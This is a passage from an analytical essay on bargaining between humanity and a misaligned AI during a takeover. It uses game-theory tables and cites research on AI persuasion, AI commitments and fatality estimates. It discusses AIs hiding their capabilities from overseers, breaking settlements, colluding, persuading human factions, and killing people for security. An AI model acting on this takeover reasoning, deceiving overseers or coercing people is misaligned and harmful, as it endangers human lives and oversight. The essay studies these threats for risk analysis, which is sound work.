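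At that stage an AI would gain a lot from a government that could order miners and electricians back to work, but it might not need one, because it could pay them instead. Most people already work for owners they have never met, and an AI with money could hire workers in one country while fighting another country's army. Having no single authority that could surrender for everyone would therefore do more to protect people from forced labour than to stop the AI from finding workers.

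An AI might also need people to leave its infrastructure intact. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know isn't written down. An AI that depended on such workers would offer generous terms for a surrender that kept the engineers working. Cotra doubts that this dependence would last. Companies have good reason to train AI on the engineers' knowledge, and a clever enough AI could work much of it out by trial and error.

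Even an AI that needed nothing from people would benefit if a government ordered its missile crews to stand down. But once the missiles were gone, the government would be useful to the AI only for stopping people from rearming, and the AI might prefer to do that itself.

### The case for destroying a side that can't promise peace

Schelling's argument suggests that an AI would offer more to people whom nobody can order to stop fighting, but the AI might decide to kill them instead. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. The post argues that killing them would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to catch every attempt.

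Disunity strengthens the post's argument, although it isn't the post's subject. If one government controlled every chip factory and research lab, an AI might accept that government's promise not to build a rival AI. If many governments and companies shared that control, the AI would have to trust all of them, including companies not yet founded.

Suppose an AI values complete control of the world at 1. As in the earlier model of resistance and breaches, it will concede at most what it would lose by destroying or disarming humanity, minus what it expects to lose from breaches. In this invented example, it expects to lose 0.01 from breaches if humans can police themselves and 0.13 if they can't. In the last row, it gives up 0.03 to watch everyone, which cuts its losses from breaches to 0.02.

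| Human side | Most it can get if destroying it costs 0.30 | If that costs 0.10 | If that costs 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United, and polices itself | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Divided | 0.17 | No settlement | No settlement |
| Divided, and the AI watches everyone | 0.25 | 0.05 | No settlement |

When the AI would lose 0.10 by destroying humanity, it would make a small concession to a united humanity but attack a divided one. However, disunity might itself increase the AI's loss, for instance because survivors would fight on for years. If the loss rose from 0.10 to 0.30, a divided humanity could get 0.17, nearly twice as much as a united one. So the objection succeeds only if scattered resistance would add little to the AI's loss.

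The danger to people also depends on how strong the AI is. One commenter on the post thinks a weak AI might kill most people because it has no other way to be sure they aren't a threat. The same commenter estimates that a very powerful AI could keep the risk from humans close to zero using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that providing several AI police officers for every person would take far fewer resources than feeding that person.

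If so, a powerful AI could rely on surveillance instead of a human promise. That would remove one reason to kill people, but it wouldn't give them any bargaining power. The danger that an AI will kill people for security is greatest when the AI is of middling strength, which is also when it has the most reason to bargain.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives some rough guesses about the danger. If misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be about 25 percent. Some would die as a by-product of industrial growth. Sparing them would probably cost the AIs less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for keeping people alive might be enough. A slight preference probably wouldn't prevent killings that helped an AI to seize or hold power, and those are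 the killings that disunity could make more likely. (The guesses don't cover settlements that the AIs largely keep.)

A scientist at the RAND Corporation argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing every human may be difficult. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in control would have no need to hurry. And an AI that only wanted security wouldn't have to kill everyone. Survivors hiding in remote places would have leverage only if they could still do the AI serious damage.

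### What could make destruction costly

An AI loses more by destroying people if it needs their work, if they can retaliate, or if some of them are its allies. Redwood Research mentions allies as a reason for an AI to kill fewer people while it is consolidating its power. A divided humanity would probably provide an AI with more allies.

An AI that needs people's work has a reason to keep them alive and cooperative, but one that only fears their attacks has a reason to disarm them as soon as it safely can. Mohseni makes the related point that a relationship based only on threats isn't mutually beneficial, because the AI would be better off if humans didn't exist.

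Most scattered groups would also have trouble doing serious damage. Goldstein notes that biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on an AI, and that many of its data centers may be inside human cities. A militia with rifles could cut a power line, but an AI with copies on several continents could probably survive that. One with a stolen nuclear weapon could do far more damage, but it might kill a million people, so other human groups would have good reason to stop it.

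The people best placed to harm an AI may be those who run what it depends on. A few thousand chip engineers could seriously harm it by stopping work, even without weapons or a leader. But they would have to stop at about the same time, and the AI could offer large sums to those who kept working.

Either kind of leverage would probably fade as the AI grew. If scattered groups could destroy 300 data centers, they could eliminate 30 percent of an AI's capacity if it had 1,000, but only 3 percent if it had 10,000. To do the same relative damage, the groups would have to grow as fast as the AI, and they would probably have less money and poorer intelligence. A nuclear-armed state could keep up for longer, especially if the AI still relied on a few large chip factories.

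People may not notice when they have lost their leverage. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, then under certain conditions every highly capable AI does best to hide its ability, even one that shares human values. One faction might therefore attack an AI that was still willing to settle, while another kept relying on a threat that no longer deterred it. Mohseni also lets humans stop AI development before it is too late, but assumes that they decide as one. In a divided world, every leading developer would have to stop.

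### Persuading the factions one at a time

Dealing with factions one at a time was slow and expensive for human conquerors. Spanish governors had to bring presents to each Mapuche chief. An AI could talk to every faction at once, and it might be very good at persuading them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Before and after most of the conversations, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters, and still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had trained against the AI.

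The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. So its advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply. The claims didn't have to be true, because people were poor at telling when their partner was making things up.

AI was also better than professional canvassers at getting people to give money. Canvassers increased the amount people donated from a £1 bonus by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

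Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans. Suppose, unrealistically, that an AI had the same 48 percent chance of persuading any human leader, and that each leader decided independently.

| What the AI needs | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| A majority of a council of fifteen that governs everyone | 44% |
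| All of twenty independent factions | Less than one in a million |
| At least one of the twenty | Almost 100% |

Disunity would therefore make it very hard for an AI to talk everyone into surrendering, but very easy to find a collaborator.

Real leaders would probably be harder to persuade. The participants were paid volunteers chatting with a stranger, and nobody told them whether the stranger was an AI. They had little to lose by changing their minds about a policy or giving away part of a £1 bonus. A militia commander would have their own life at stake, comrades to consult and good reason to distrust messages from an enemy, and could refuse to read them.

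Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues questioned again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. A faction that agreed to a ceasefire might change its mind within a year. But an AI could keep talking to it, and even a brief agreement would be enough if the faction handed over its weapons during that time.

An AI that could watch everyone closely might not need to persuade them. It could arrest saboteurs before they acted, which would make a settlement safer for it. But it could arrest resistance fighters the same way, so people would lose the means to defend the settlement if the AI broke it.

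### Commitments that an AI could make and humans couldn't

In Schelling's examples, people hold themselves to a position with bets they would lose, or union members they would anger, by conceding. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni 2026) suggests that advanced AIs may be able to make commitments that humans can't. In its model, two AIs, Alice and Bob, each commit before bargaining to a program that decides what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. Each program can take the other into account. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if they couldn't agree.

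If an AI used Alice's program against humans, their disunity could help them. The AI might be able to predict that a single cabinet would give in, but it would struggle to prove this about every militia in the world. Without that proof, it would settle for half instead of demanding everything. However, it would go to war with any faction that insisted on more than half.

An AI might also commit to never rewarding people for losing control of their own side. A government would then gain nothing by creating forces it couldn't call off. But most factions don't exist as a bargaining tactic, and the commitment wouldn't make them any less dangerous.

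In the model, Alice can also close the channel through which she learns of Bob's commitments, to show him that they can't influence her. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because Bob might do the same. Closing the channel would be a poor tactic for an AI facing hundreds of human factions, since it would no longer know which of them were about to attack.

In the model, all commitments are fully credible, neither side has private information and only two agents bargain. Humans meet none of these conditions. They might be unable to check an AI's program, and a divided humanity has no single program for the AI to check. An AI might still read human laws, budgets and messages more easily than humans could read its code, which would make it better at telling which threats were real.

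*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists extortion and mistaken commitments among the dangers of AIs that can bind themselves. It includes limiting that ability among the possible remedies. Competing developers would find such a limit hard to keep, because an AI that could bind itself might win better deals for its owner.

### Whether the AI would keep its word

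Human disunity would matter less if the AI was going to break the settlement anyway, as *If Anyone Builds It* argues it would. An AI probably wouldn't value honesty for its own sake, and once it was superintelligent, nobody could punish it for cheating. Even if it could bind itself, people couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. A young AI might sincerely mean to keep a promise, but its more capable successor could feel no more bound by it than an adult feels by a promise made at age four.

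If Anyone Builds It compares people in this position to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The buyer should pay only if the car is more than 80 percent likely to work. In the earlier war example, fighting was worth 0.08 to humans, and the midpoint of the bargaining range gave them 0.18. Assuming a broken settlement would leave them with nothing, they should accept that share only if they think the AI is at least 44 percent likely to keep its word.

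Division can push people into deals that fail this test. In another of the site's examples, a reckless company is two months away from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy a rival lab's AI. The rival lab is therefore tempted to trust its AI, even though it can't check the AI's promises. If one government controlled both companies, it could stop the reckless one and take its time.

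Two superintelligences might be able to trust each other by reading each other's code. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. People can't analyze an AI well enough to prove that it will cooperate with them.

This argument is strong against giving up all human leverage in return for a promise, but weaker against a settlement with an AI that people can still hurt, because such an AI has a practical reason to keep its word. Mohseni advises people to build any device for binding an AI while they can still halt its development, since terms agreed later will reflect the AI's greater power. But the device would have to keep binding an AI that might eventually outthink whoever enforces it.

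### Division among the AIs

The AI side may be divided too. Goldstein uses Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who holds off a crowd of twenty, with the AIs as the crowd. If developers built AIs that thought in very different ways, the AIs might find it hard to organize an attack. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs rights within existing countries, so that they would be loyal to those countries rather than to an AI government.

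Independent developers are more likely to create such variety, which is a point in favor of human disunity that Schelling's argument doesn't include. But independence would help little if many developers used copies of the same model. Hammond and colleagues also warn that AIs may collude even when people want them to compete.

If the AIs stayed divided, they would have the same trouble promising peace as humans do. One AI could sign a settlement while another released a virus. Redwood Research thinks mass deaths become more likely if there are many rogue AIs, because at least one of them may benefit from a pandemic. AIs in an industrial race might also fall behind if they spared resources for people.

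Mohseni models a similar problem, in which honest AIs leave people 20 percent of their resources, while cheats keep everything and grow faster. The cheats spread unless monitors take more than 20 percent from them on average. If other AIs do the monitoring, the outcome also depends on how many cheats there are at the start, because more cheats mean fewer honest monitors. If the average penalty starts at 40 percent and falls as cheats become more common, the cheats die out if they begin as less than half the population and take over if they begin as more than half. A settlement with many AIs would therefore need outside enforcement, which humans could provide only while they were strong enough.

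### A joint promise with scattered defenses

Humans could try to get the benefits of both unity and division by making one promise of peace while many separate groups keep the means to resist. Britain has a version of this for nuclear war. Each prime minister writes letters of instruction that the commanders of the country's missile submarines open if an attack has destroyed the government, so an enemy can't prevent retaliation just by killing the cabinet.

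The joint promise would need an organization that could speak for the major powers, detect human attacks on the AI and stop most of them. When it failed to stop one, it would have to punish the attackers and compensate the AI. The scattered defenses would need people who could act without orders, in enough places that the AI couldn't capture them all at once. They would have to refrain from attacking as long as the AI kept to the settlement, and the AI would have to know they existed. Goldstein mentions an old proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard to publish "price lists", which might match each human city to a computing cluster. From such a list, the AI would know what it would lose by attacking, and scattered groups would know how much to retaliate.

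Somebody would also have to decide whether the AI had broken the settlement. Suppose each of twenty groups has a 1 percent chance per year of wrongly concluding that it has. The table shows what happens if one, two or three groups must agree before any can strike. The last two columns give the chance that enough groups would respond to a real attack, depending on how likely each group is to survive it and be willing to fight.

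| Groups that must agree | Chance of a mistaken strike within ten years | Chance of a response if each group is 10% likely to fight | If each is 50% likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 87% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| Two | 16% | 61% | Almost 100% |
| Three | 1% | 32% | Almost 100% |

Requiring three of the groups to agree prevents almost all the mistakes and barely weakens the threat if the groups are fairly determined, but it makes the threat much less convincing if they are likely to lose their nerve. It also works only if the groups can communicate during an attack, when the AI would be trying to cut them off, and if their errors are independent. An AI that could forge evidence might fool all of them at once.

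The two halves of the arrangement conflict most directly over control. An organization strong enough to disarm a rogue militia could also disarm the loyal resistance, and an AI that captured or persuaded its leaders could make it do so. To police the groups, the organization would probably want a list of their members and weapons, and the AI might steal that list. Without one, the organization couldn't assure the AI that rogues had carried out a particular attack.

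The AI would also object to the arrangement, because it would be making concessions for safety while thousands of people kept the means to attack it. It would therefore concede less than it would for full disarmament, or insist on disarmament first. Humans would have to refuse to disarm, because the threat of attack might be their only way to make the AI keep its word.

The conflict is milder if people keep only the power to stop working. Engineers, miners and power companies could promise never to attack the AI while remaining free to strike if it broke the settlement. The organization could then ban private weapons without weakening the threat of a strike, and a strike called by mistake would reduce production for a while instead of starting a war. But strikes will hurt the AI only until it can run the mines and factories itself.
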